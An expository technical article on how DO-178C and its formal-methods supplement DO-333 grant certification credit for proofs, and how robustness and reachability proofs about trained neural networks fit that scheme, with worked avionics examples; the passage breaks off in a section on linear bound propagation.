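# Certification credit for neural network proofs under DO-333

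## How airborne software is certified and how learned software differs

DO-178C is the standard developers follow to get civil aircraft software approved. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. DO-333, one of DO-178C's supplements, covers formal methods, which are techniques for proving mathematically that software has a stated property. Under DO-333, a developer can submit a proof in place of some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C otherwise requires. The committee that wrote DO-333 had in mind conventional code, which people write from requirements. Researchers can now also prove some properties of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. They can prove, for example, that no small disturbance of a given input changes the output. Whether such a proof can count towards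 approval in the same way depends first on what the approval process requires of software and why a trained network fits those requirements badly.

### Standards, authorities and credit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft and their equipment in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so for the European Union. A company that seeks their approval is called an applicant. The airworthiness regulations, not DO-178C, legally bind an applicant.

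The FAA and EASA both recognise DO-178C through guidance documents. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), usually cited as AC 20-115D, describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the regulations on software, and is not itself a regulation. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) has much the same wording. A means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing that a product meets a rule or an objective. In Europe, an applicant may propose a different means, but must show that it gives an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it product by product. An applicant who chooses DO-178C must meet every objective for the software's level.

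An objective is a result that the applicant must show, such as source code complying with its requirements. DO-178C also describes activities for achieving each result, though an applicant may plan others if the authority agrees. Certification credit is the authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies an objective, wholly or partly. A proof can therefore be correct and useful to the engineers but receive no credit because it doesn't help satisfy any objective the applicant must meet.

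### From requirement to object code

*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the chain of documents and code that a project produces under DO-178B. The current edition of the standard keeps that chain. An invented low-fuel warning illustrates it.

The system requirement is to warn the crew when fuel runs low. Software engineers refine it into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. In this case, it must set the warning within two seconds of the measured quantity falling below 500 kg, if the fuel sensor is healthy. From these requirements, the engineers develop low-level requirements and a software architecture. The low-level requirements are detailed enough to code from directly. For example, one might require the software to compare the filtered reading with the stored limit every 100 milliseconds.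 The architecture defines the software's components and how they exchange data. Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements and the architecture, and a compiler turns it into executable object code, the binary that runs on the aircraft's computer.

Every step has objectives for the document itself and for its relation to the step above. For example, the low-level requirements must be accurate, consistent and verifiable, and they must also comply with the high-level requirements and trace to them. Engineers meet these objectives mostly by review and analysis until they reach the object code, which they test on both normal and abnormal inputs. DO-178C calls good behaviour on abnormal inputs "robustness", a term that has a narrower, mathematical meaning for neural networks.

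The design assurance level (DAL) determines how many objectives apply. It ranges from A, for software whose failure can be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The system safety process assigns the level before software work under DO-178C starts. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C level by level. Each level keeps the demands of the one below it and adds to them.

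| Level | Main additions | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| E | No objectives | None |
| D | High-level requirements that refine the system requirements; object code that complies with them | None |
| C | Low-level requirements; source code that complies with them; accurate algorithms | Every statement runs |
| B | Further checks of verifiability and fit with the target computer; independent verification of many results | Every decision also takes every outcome |
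| A | Independent verification of more results | Each condition also affects its decision independently |

According to Holloway and Graydon, level A differs from level B only in the degree of confidence required. The applicant has to supply stronger evidence, but the software does not have to satisfy any new property.

### Doing what was asked, and nothing else

Traceability is the record of links between each requirement, the requirements below it and the code. Following the links down shows that no requirement was forgotten, and following them up shows that each piece of code has a reason to exist. Some requirements have no parent because they come from a design choice, such as the 100-millisecond cycle above. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the developers must pass them to the system safety assessors, who check that the requirements introduce no hazard.

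Engineers also write tests from the requirements rather than the code, because a test written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code does. Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code those tests ran, to check whether they were thorough. Holloway stresses in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that this analysis is not a kind of testing.

Suppose one line of code sets the warning: `if (fuel_low && sensor_ok) warn = 1;`. A single test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the decision is false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. That takes three tests here: one with both conditions true, one with only `fuel_low` false, and one with only `sensor_ok`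 false.

Suppose a programmer has left in a branch that silences the warning in a maintenance mode that no requirement mentions. Tests written from the requirements are unlikely to enter that branch, so the coverage report will probably show lines that never ran, and the engineers have to find out why. Brown and colleagues explain that such a gap means a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is dead or deactivated.

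Tests show that the code does what the requirements specify, while traceability and coverage support the claim that it does nothing else. This support is limited because all of the code can run under test and still fail on an untested value. The coverage thresholds are also matters of judgement. Holloway found that the official rationale for statement coverage at level C amounts to the committee having "deemed" it satisfactory, and that MC/DC was a compromise, based on experience from three aircraft programmes, because testing the logic exhaustively was impractical.

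DO-178C contains no method for deciding what would be safe. It assumes that the requirements already include everything needed for safety, so software that correctly implements them is safe. If a requirement is wrong or missing, an applicant can meet every objective and still field dangerous software.

Three companion documents adapt or extend this scheme. DO-331 covers development from models, such as diagrams that engineers can simulate. DO-333 covers formal methods, and Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 Case Studies*, describe it as changes and additions to the objectives, activities and records of DO-178C. DO-330 covers tool qualification, which shows that engineers can rely on a software tool when nobody checks its output by other means. The supplements do not stand alone, so a project that uses DO-333 must still comply with DO-178C. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* notes that, with DO-333,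 applicants no longer have to justify formal methods as an alternative method before obtaining credit for them, as long as the proof meets the supplement's conditions.

### What a trained network is

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers, each fed by the one before. Write $x$ for the input, a list of numbers, and set $h_0 = x$. Each hidden layer then computes

$$h_k = \max(0,\; W_k h_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, L-1,$$

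and the last layer gives the output $y = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L$. The matrices $W_k$ hold the weights and the vectors $b_k$ hold constants known as biases. The maximum applies to each entry separately. An entry of $h_k$ is the output of one rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive sum through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

The ReLUs put bends in an otherwise straight line. For example, a network with one input $x$ and two units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x - 1)$, might have the output $y = h_1 - 2h_2$. This output is zero for negative $x$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and then falls along $2 - x$. Larger networks have far more bends, in many dimensions.

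Early guidance from both authorities concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers collect examples of inputs with the correct outputs. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights and biases to reduce the error on those examples. After training, the developers freeze these values, leaving a fixed function $y = f(x)$. Goodloe uses this formulation in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* to set up the problem of proving properties of the network. A frozen network of this kind contains no randomness, but it is difficult to verify because nobody wrote down what $f$ should do between the examples.

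### Where the chain breaks

In the two-unit network, an engineer can still explain that the weight −2 turns the rising line into a falling one. In a network with thousands of weights, if an auditor asks why a weight has its value, the engineer can answer only that the value lowered the error in training. A single weight can influence the output over a large part of the input range, and a requirement on the output constrains many weights jointly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe this as a traceability problem, because people cannot interpret the weights and engineers therefore have little to link to a requirement. Slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), place the break in traceability at the low-level design, which a machine now produces.

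Engineers may still be able to write the requirements at the top of the chain for learned software. Collins Aerospace, for example, built a small neural network that suggests cruise altitudes to pilots, in place of a computationally heavy algorithm, and engineers can state what such a function should return. Perception tasks are much harder to specify. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird, other than a large collection of pictures.

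Structural coverage also fails, because the code that runs a network is a few nested loops that multiply, add and apply the ReLU. The same lines serve every weight, so one input runs them all. Even if the ReLU is written as a branch, `if (s < 0) s = 0;`, a single input will usually leave some units with negative sums and others with positive ones, so the decision takes both outcomes. The decision has only one condition, so that test achieves MC/DC too. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that one test case can give 100% coverage.

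Code coverage would be just as high for a neural network with random weights as for a trained one. Any unwanted behaviour comes from the weights, so a tool that counts executed lines of code does not detect it. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead, but Goodloe considers that target easy to reach and not very meaningful.

On paper, both problems start at level C, because level D involves neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage. That helps somewhat with an advisory function that has a pilot in the loop, but the underlying concern remains how anyone would know that the network does nothing beyond its intended function.

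### Learning assurance

EASA has proposed learning assurance to extend the older methods to components that learn from data. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA's 2024 concept paper, uses the term for the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The actions also give adequate confidence that the resulting component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises well enough to unseen data, and is robust. The emphasis moves from the reason behind each line of code to the quality of the data, the training and the checks on the result.

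Two terms define the scope of these activities. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions and input ranges in which the learned component is meant to work. For a network that estimates landing distance, the ODD might give ranges for aircraft weight, wind, temperature and runway slope. EASA uses it to set constraints on the data, both for training and in service. The machine learning (ML) constituent is the trained model or models plus the processing that prepares their inputs and handles their outputs, treated as one unit for assurance. It sits between the whole system and the individual items of software and hardware. Engineers need this extra layer because a network's behaviour depends on the inputs it gets from the surrounding code. If that code scales a camera image wrongly, for example, the network receives a different input.

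Engineers traditionally draw the development life cycle as a V, with requirements refined into code on the way down and verification on the way up. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers write requirements for the ML constituent, collect and prepare data, train the model, and verify it against its requirements. In the second, they convert the trained model into an inference model that runs on the aircraft, integrate it with conventional software and hardware, and verify it again. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress the transition between the two Vs, where developers must show that the conversion preserves the model's performance.

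The industry standard now in preparation also follows the W. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, G-34/WG-114, has worked on machine learning in aviation since 2019 and is drafting the standard as ARP6983 / ED-324. The first issue will cover only frozen models from supervised learning, up to level C. SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until the authorities recognise a finished standard, applicants settle their means of compliance project by project, through issue papers with the FAA and certification review items with EASA.

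## What DO-333 accepts as a formal analysis

DO-333 defines a formal method as "a formal model combined with a formal analysis". AdaCore, which sells compilers and proof tools, quotes this definition in its guide *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*. The model can be a set of requirements, a design diagram or the source code itself, as long as its notation has a mathematically defined syntax (which statements are well formed) and semantics (what each statement means). The analysis is a procedure for establishing that the model has some property. It must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false.

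Brown and colleagues, who helped draft DO-333 and described its proposed text in 2010, point out that a team can write its requirements in logic without having to comply with the supplement. DO-333 applies when the team wants a formal analysis to count as verification evidence. The team may then use proof for a single property or for most of the verification.

The supplement covers three families of technique. Deductive methods prove the property as a theorem from the text of the program, usually with a theorem prover and some human help. Model checking explores every state that a model can reach and produces a counterexample if the property fails. Abstract interpretation computes a simplified description, such as a range of values for each variable, that covers everything the program can do. If the description includes no errors of a given kind, the program has none. However, the description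 may include errors that the real program can't make, which cause false alarms.

### A proof about the low-fuel warning

The low-fuel warning is small enough to prove by hand. Suppose the engineers decide to smooth out sensor noise by averaging the last two readings, which arrive 100 milliseconds apart. The low-level requirement is now to set the warning exactly when the sensor is healthy and the mean of the last two readings is below 500 kg. The programmer writes two lines:

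```
mean = (previous + current) / 2;
warn = sensor_ok && (mean < 500);
```

The processor uses 16-bit integers, which hold values from −32,768 to 32,767.

To prove anything about this code, the engineers first turn the requirement into a function contract. A contract has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which fixes the outputs. With $p$ for the previous reading and $c$ for the current one, the precondition is

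$$0 \le p \le 16000 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le c \le 16000,$$

and the postcondition is

$$\mathit{warn} = 1 \iff \mathit{sensor\_ok} = 1 \ \text{and}\ p + c < 1000.$$

The proof starts from the precondition, which keeps $p + c$ between 0 and 32,000. The sum therefore fits in 16 bits, and the computer's result equals the true sum. Integer division rounds a non-negative number down, so `mean` is below 500 exactly when $p + c$ is below 1000. The second line of code then sets `warn` as the postcondition requires. The proof covers every pair of readings within the range, about 256 million in all.

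Suppose the tanks hold 20,000 kg. Two full-tank readings add to 40,000, which on most 16-bit processors wraps round to −25,536. The mean becomes −12,768, and the crew of a fully fuelled aircraft gets a low-fuel warning. Engineers who tested only around the 500 kg threshold would miss this. A theorem prover would not complete the proof with 20,000 in the precondition, because the first step would fail.

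AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes a project in which contracts serve as the low-level requirements and the applicant claims credit for proofs in place of some testing.

### Three conditions on the method

In *DO-178C*, Cofer (2012) describes the supplement's guidance on verification and lists three general conditions that an applicant must meet to get credit for such a proof.

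The first is that every notation in the analysis has an unambiguous, mathematically defined syntax and semantics. Otherwise two engineers, or an engineer and a tool, could interpret the same statement differently, and it would be unclear what the proof had established. In the fuel example, `/` must discard the remainder and an integer must have 16 bits in both the prover and the compiler.

The applicant must also justify the claim that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it may not. A sound tool may still raise false alarms. These take engineers time to investigate, but a false proof is more serious because it hides an error, and nothing else may catch that error if the proof has replaced a test. Some useful techniques are not sound in this sense. Bounded model checking, for example, examines executions only up to a fixed length. Urban and Miné (2021)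 explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that it can find errors near the start of a run but can't prove that a program has none.

Urban and Miné add that tools are often sound only within limits. A tool may handle only part of a programming language, or it may treat the computer's rounded floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. A prover that treated integers as unbounded would have passed the fuel warning with 20,000 kg tanks. The difference between ideal and machine arithmetic also affects proofs about neural networks.

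It is less clear what evidence of soundness an applicant should submit. Joyce, who helped write the draft, raised this concern about it in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). He distinguished between the soundness of the formalism, the software tool, any axioms the engineers add, and their assumptions about the subject matter. For a cockpit display project, Cofer supports the soundness of the formalism by citing published work on the model checker's algorithms. The program that implements those algorithms could still have bugs, which are a matter for tool qualification.

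Third, the applicant must describe and justify every assumption. Cofer's examples are assumptions about the target computer and about the range of the data. The fuel proof makes both kinds, assuming 16-bit integers and a limit of 16,000 kg. To justify the limit, the engineers would need to know the capacity of the tanks and what readings a faulty sensor can send. They could drop the limit by computing the sum in 32 bits, since the contract would then hold for any pair of 16-bit readings.

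Cofer also lists false hypotheses among the common errors that the supplement should help applicants avoid. If two assumptions contradict each other, no input satisfies both, so every statement about the permitted inputs is trivially true. For example, a prover would accept the fuel contract, or its opposite, if the precondition required a reading to be both above and below 500.

### Turning requirements into logic

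DO-333 also adds objectives for the use of formal analysis itself. The applicant must show that the method is correctly defined, justified and appropriate, and that any translation of requirements into a formal notation is correct. The applicant must also show that the analysis cases, procedures and results are correct, and explain any discrepancies. An analysis case is roughly the counterpart of a test case, such as one property to be proved of one model under stated assumptions.

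These additional objectives appear in the supplement's tables for high-level requirements, design and source code, but not in its table for executable object code. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains the difference in *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), which is an informational paper rather than official guidance. A proof about object code does not change the objectives for that code, but FM-10, a further objective in the table on checking the verification itself, then applies.

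Translating requirements into formal statements deserves particular care because a prover cannot check the formal statement against what the engineers meant. According to Brown and colleagues, a review or analysis should demonstrate that the formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the informal one, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the original. The same test applies when engineers simplify code or a design to make it easier to analyse.

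Joyce illustrates the idea with a power controller that has three inputs, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Input $x$ turns the power on and $z$ turns it off. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out $y$. In one version, the power stays off after $z$ until the next $x$. A model checker would confirm this property of the model, but the real controller doesn't have it, because $y$ can also turn the power on. A conservative model that omits $y$ has to allow for the power coming on without $x$. Engineers can prove fewer properties with this model, but the ones they prove also hold for the real controller.

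The fuel warning has a similar problem. Its high-level requirement allows two seconds for the warning to come on after the quantity falls below 500 kg. An engineer might formalise this as "if the readings stay below 500 for two seconds, the warning is on by the end". The averaging code satisfies that statement, since two low readings in a row are enough. But suppose the reading drops from 510 to 499 for one cycle and then recovers. The mean never falls below 500, so the crew gets no warning, although the English requirement arguably calls for one. The proof would be correct but would not show that the software meets its requirement. Only a reviewer who compares the formal statement with the English one is likely to notice, and the engineers then have to change either the requirement or the code.

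Joyce thought it unclear what would acceptably demonstrate that a model is conservative when the original is informal. The draft text he quotes says that a large gap between the informal requirement and the formal one may be hard to review.

### Where proof can replace review or test

Cofer and Brown et al. both go through the life cycle and identify the objectives that formal analysis can help meet. The table below combines their accounts.

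| Item | What formal analysis may establish | What people still review or test |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Compliance with system requirements, if both are formal; accuracy; consistency; verifiability | Fidelity to any informal original; reasons for derived requirements |
| Low-level requirements | Compliance with high-level requirements; consistency; accuracy of algorithms | Reasons for derived requirements; anything left in prose |
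| Architecture | Compatibility with high-level requirements; consistency; separation between software partitions | Any aspect that the model omits |
| Source code | Compliance with low-level requirements and architecture; accuracy; consistency | Code that no requirement calls for |
| Executable object code | Compliance with both levels of requirements; robustness to abnormal inputs | Behaviour on the target computer |

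The supplement changes little for the levels above the object code. DO-178C already allows analysis there, and Brown and colleagues treat proof as a particular case of it. Some of the credit is almost a by-product of writing things formally. Being able to express a requirement in the chosen notation is evidence that it is verifiable, as being able to write a test case for it would be. An automatic syntax checker can show that the requirement conforms to the notation's standard.

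To show traceability by proof, engineers must establish that the output of a development step fully satisfies its input, and that each part of the output is necessary to satisfy some part of the input. The second condition rules out additions that the input doesn't require. A derived requirement has no parent requirement, so this proof can't justify it, and people have to review whether it is correct and needed.

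Proof has its clearest advantage over testing when a requirement contains "always" or "never". For example, a model checker can determine whether software ever commands two incompatible modes at once by exploring every reachable state, which a finite set of tests generally cannot do.

The drafting group found executable object code the hardest to write guidance for, because DO-178B envisaged only testing for it. Engineers can analyse this code directly if they have a formal model of how the processor executes it. More often, they prove properties of the source code and must then show property preservation, meaning that those properties still hold for the object code.

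*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how projects show property preservation between source code and binary. Engineers avoid language features that are hard to trace into the binary, choose compiler options that keep the program's control flow intact, and use traceability analyses from the compiler vendor. They could instead qualify the compiler, but few projects do because of the effort. For a neural network, property preservation also has to cover the conversion from the trained model to the inference model.

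Formal analysis does not remove the need to test. Brown and colleagues wrote that testing "will always remain mandatory" and would be the primary means of verifying object code. Tests on the target computer run the real binary on the real processor, so they can expose a mistake in the engineers' model of either. The fuel contract, for example, doesn't cover whether the function runs every 100 milliseconds when the processor is busy. If it doesn't, the warning may come late even though the proof is still valid.

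### What replaces structural coverage

A proof doesn't execute the code, so structural coverage can't measure how thorough the proof is. An applicant who drops structural coverage still has to find missing requirements and unneeded code some other way. Moy and Ledinot describe the four activities that DO-333 uses instead.

One DO-333 objective is to show that the formal analysis completely covers each requirement. A proof does this because it covers all permitted inputs, but only under its assumptions, so the engineers must verify those assumptions for this objective too.

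The set of requirements must also be complete with respect to the intended function, which means it must specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. The high-level fuel requirement does neither. It does not specify what the warning should do when the sensor is faulty, and a program that left the warning on permanently would satisfy it. The word "exactly" in the low-level requirement closes both gaps, but the engineers would have to add a requirement to close them at the higher level. Under the proposed text that Brown and colleagues describe, an applicant who cannot demonstrate completeness has to go back to structural coverage.

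Moy and Ledinot caution that this check doesn't find every missing requirement. If everyone has forgotten that the crew also needs an audible alert, the requirements for the visual warning can be complete without it.

The engineers must next show that there is no unintended data flow, meaning that each output depends only on the inputs that the requirements mention. The low-fuel warning should depend on the two readings and the sensor's health. If a programmer had left in the branch that silences the warning in maintenance mode, a data-flow analysis would list the maintenance setting as a fourth input. The proof of the contract would also fail, because the warning would sometimes be off when the postcondition required it to be on.

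Extraneous code, meaning code that traces to no requirement, can pass all these checks if it never runs. For example, if a constant permanently disables maintenance mode, the contract holds for every execution and the proof succeeds, even though the maintenance branch is still in the program. DO-333 assigns the search for extraneous code to "review or analysis (other than formal)". Moy and Ledinot explain this restriction with a result from computability theory, which implies that any practical formal tool will miss some extraneous code and so would be unsound for finding it.

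Joyce reports that the drafting group thought it practical to establish coverage of a software component by proof or by test, but not by a combination. If engineers rely on any testing to show that a component's object code complies with its requirements, they need conventional structural coverage for that component. Joyce also worried that engineers seldom used formal methods to look for unintended functions. Without a practical way to do so, an applicant might have to run almost as many tests as before.

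For the fuel warning, the applicant could use the proof to claim credit for showing that the source code complies with its low-level requirement. With evidence of property preservation, the proof also shows that the object code complies with that requirement and handles every abnormal reading the precondition allows. The four activities replace the three MC/DC tests that level A would otherwise require. The applicant still has to test the two-second deadline on the target computer, and reviewers still have to agree that averaging two readings is an acceptable interpretation of the original request.

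### Proof in industrial projects

Airbus was using proof in place of some tests before DO-333 existed. Under DO-178B it had to present proof as an alternative method, and Joyce says that persuading the authorities to accept this for the A380 was apparently not trivial. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus has used unit proof since 2002 in place of unit tests, which check one function at a time. According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

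The procedure resembles the fuel example on a larger scale. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements in logic. A programmer then writes the module in C, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that each function meets its requirements. The tool also extracts the flow of data and control from the code, which an engineer compares with the design. Airbus claims credit from this for one objective in particular, that executable code complies with its low-level requirements. Its engineers separately analyse the compiler's output to show that the proved properties still hold in the compiled code. For coverage, they check by hand that each contract determines every output under every condition, and an independent reviewer searches the source for unreachable code.

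Airbus's high-level requirements remained informal, so the company still tested the integrated software against them, including its timing and hardware interaction. Unit proof also misses some errors between functions. Souyris and colleagues give the example of a function written with a wrong assumption about what another function it calls does. Both functions can satisfy their own contracts and still fail in combination. Moy and Ledinot found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra work on compiler output, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs when the software changes.

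Airbus used two further tools on the binary. aiT uses a model of the processor to compute an upper bound on how long a task can take, and Stackanalyzer computes an upper bound on how much memory a task's stack can occupy. Both helped meet DO-178B verification objectives. Brown and colleagues write that proof can replace tests for these two properties, while Moy and Ledinot write that Airbus doesn't regard such analyses as an alternative to testing. Either way, the credit covers only timing and memory, and neither tool can show that the software computes the right answer.

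When Urban and Miné wrote their review, Airbus was using or considering a wider set of tools that depend on one another. Frama-C, which performs unit proof, completes 95% of its proof obligations automatically, but it assumes that the program has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows. Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool, checks the whole program for those errors. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, guarantees that the binary behaves like the source, provided the source has no undefined behaviour, which Astrée also checks. Combining the tools makes DO-333's third general condition, on assumptions, easier to meet, because one tool can prove what another assumes.

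Dassault Aviation experimented with proof for a different objective, robustness to abnormal inputs, on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. The engineers had a few hundred assertions to prove, mostly that a value stays within a range. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them, and deductive methods dealt with the rest. The analysis took roughly a person-month to set up and saved about a person-month on each later release. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that the saving was in manual analysis, because Dassault had never checked these assertions by testing.

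Cofer shows how model checking might earn credit, using the example of software that decides what appears on cockpit displays. Engineers at Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, translated the software's high-level requirements from English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Independent reviewers compared each formal statement with its English original. The low-level requirements were design diagrams with 16,117 blocks. A model checker examined 563 properties of the diagrams and found 98 errors. One of the five subsystems, with 2,941 blocks, had about $10^{37}$ possible states, far too many to test one by one. Cofer matches this work to the objectives that high-level requirements be verifiable and conform to standards, and that low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. The project still tested the source code conventionally, and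 the proofs did not replace any of those tests.

NASA expected that developers would need more guidance than DO-333 itself provides, so after the document came out, it paid for worked examples. *DO-333 Case Studies* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system with two redundant channels. It focuses on evidence that could satisfy the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C, which covers reviews, analyses and tests. The studies are weaker precedents than Airbus's unit proofs, which authorities accepted for aircraft in service, because the system is a teaching example and the studies don't amount to a complete certification effort.

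## What robustness and reachability proofs show about a neural network

Like the proof for the low-fuel warning, a proof about a neural network shows that for every input in a given range, the output meets a stated condition. But there is no short argument from a network's weights like the one for the warning's two lines of code, so verification tools compute bounds on the network's output or search through cases.

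### Input-output properties

Let $f$ be the network, $X$ a set of inputs and $Y$ a set of acceptable outputs. An input-output property states that

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Y.$$

$X$ is the precondition and $Y$ is the postcondition. $X$ is usually a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. Collins Aerospace, for example, has published three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the properties that come with these networks as "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the inputs lie in certain ranges.

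Tools usually turn such a property into a question about bounds. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) calls this range verification. The tool looks for numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that $\alpha \le f(x) \le \beta$ for every $x$ in $X$. If the property requires an output between $a$ and $b$, it holds when $a \le \alpha$ and $\beta \le b$. Minus and plus infinity are always correct bounds, so the difficulty is finding tight ones.

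An input-output proof does not establish what the network does outside $X$ or which value in $Y$ is correct. Suppose the property requires the network to predict a remaining life between 100 and 200 hours for some range of sensor readings. A network that always predicts 150 hours satisfies it.

### Local robustness

Local robustness is an input-output property in which $X$ is a small neighbourhood of one chosen input $x_0$. For a network that picks the class with the highest score, it states that

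$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i f_i(x_0).$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change in any single input, so each input may change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. If the output is a number rather than a class, the requirement becomes $|f(x) - f(x_0)| \le \delta$ for some tolerance $\delta$. Collins perturbed between 2 and 16 inputs at a time for its remaining-life networks, by 5% to 40%.

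This property does not depend on whether the network's answer is correct. If the network misclassifies $x_0$, a robustness proof shows that it misclassifies all the neighbours in the same way. A network with a constant output is robust everywhere.

A robustness proof applies only within its neighbourhood. For a network with five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each neighbourhood is a box with sides of 0.1, and filling the input range takes $10^5$ boxes. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, it would take $10^{3072}$. Proofs around a few thousand test points therefore leave nearly all of the input range unexamined. Even unlimited computing time could not prove robustness everywhere, because a network that distinguishes two classes changes its answer at some boundary, and inputs close enough to that boundary can't be robust.

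### A controller and a model of the aircraft

Some networks act repeatedly on a system that responds to them. An autopilot network reads the aircraft's state, sets the controls, and then reads the state that resulted. A property of the network alone isn't enough to establish whether the aircraft stays safe, so the proof must also include a model of the aircraft.

Write $s(t)$ for the state at time $t$, for example altitude, speed and pitch. Suppose the controller runs every $\Delta$ seconds and holds its output until the next run. Then

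$$\dot{s}(t) = g(s(t), u_k), \qquad u_k = f(s(k\Delta)), \qquad k\Delta \le t < (k+1)\Delta,$$

where $g$ is the model of the aircraft's motion. If the starting state can be anywhere in a set $S_0$, the reachable set $R(t)$ contains every state that the system can be in at time $t$. A safety property requires $R(t)$ to avoid a set of unsafe states at all times up to some limit $T$. Other properties require $R(T)$ to lie inside a goal region.

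Such a proof can be no more reliable than $g$. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes an aviation example, a simplified collision avoidance system called VerticalCAS. The pilot's aircraft is descending, and another aircraft is flying about 130 feet below it. Every second, one of nine small networks issues an advisory such as "do not descend", and the pilot responds with an acceleration, often chosen from three options. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten steps. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, three tools proved that they do if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. With the same networks, two of those tools found a violation when the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

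The requirement as written covers every choice the pilot could make, but neither assumption does. Even the pessimistic assumption leaves some choices unchecked, and an acceleration that looks harmless now could lead to a worse advisory later.

Whether a property can be proved also depends on timing assumptions. Three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into its target range in time if the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and it found a run that misses the target.

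Closed-loop proofs of this kind also end at time $T$, which in these benchmarks is at most 40 seconds. For an unlimited horizon, engineers can look for an invariant set: a set $I$ that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system never leaves. In discrete time, the last condition is

$$s \in I \;\Rightarrow\; F(s, f(s)) \in I,$$

where $F$ gives the state one step later. Safety at all later steps then follows by induction. The condition involves only one step, so engineers can combine the controller, the dynamics and the description of $I$ into a single network and check an ordinary input-output property. A related benchmark, on the stability of a quadrotor's controller, approximates the equations of motion with another trained network so that everything consists of ReLUs. That makes the proof easier, but the proof is then about the approximation.

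### Interval and linear bounds

Interval propagation is the simplest way to bound a network's output. It starts with the lower and upper limits of each input. The largest possible value of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The smallest uses the opposite limits. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method applies it to both limits. The method repeats these steps layer by layer until it reaches the output.

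Consider a network with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The property to prove is $y \le 1.5$. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and interval propagation gives a range of 0 to 2 for $y$. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. The property holds because $y = |x_1 - x_2|$, which never exceeds 1. For $y$ to reach 2, both units would have to equal 1, but at least one is always zero. Interval propagation does not account for this because it bounds each unit separately.

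Linear bound propagation keeps more of it. Instead of two numbers, the tool bounds each ReLU by two straight lines. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

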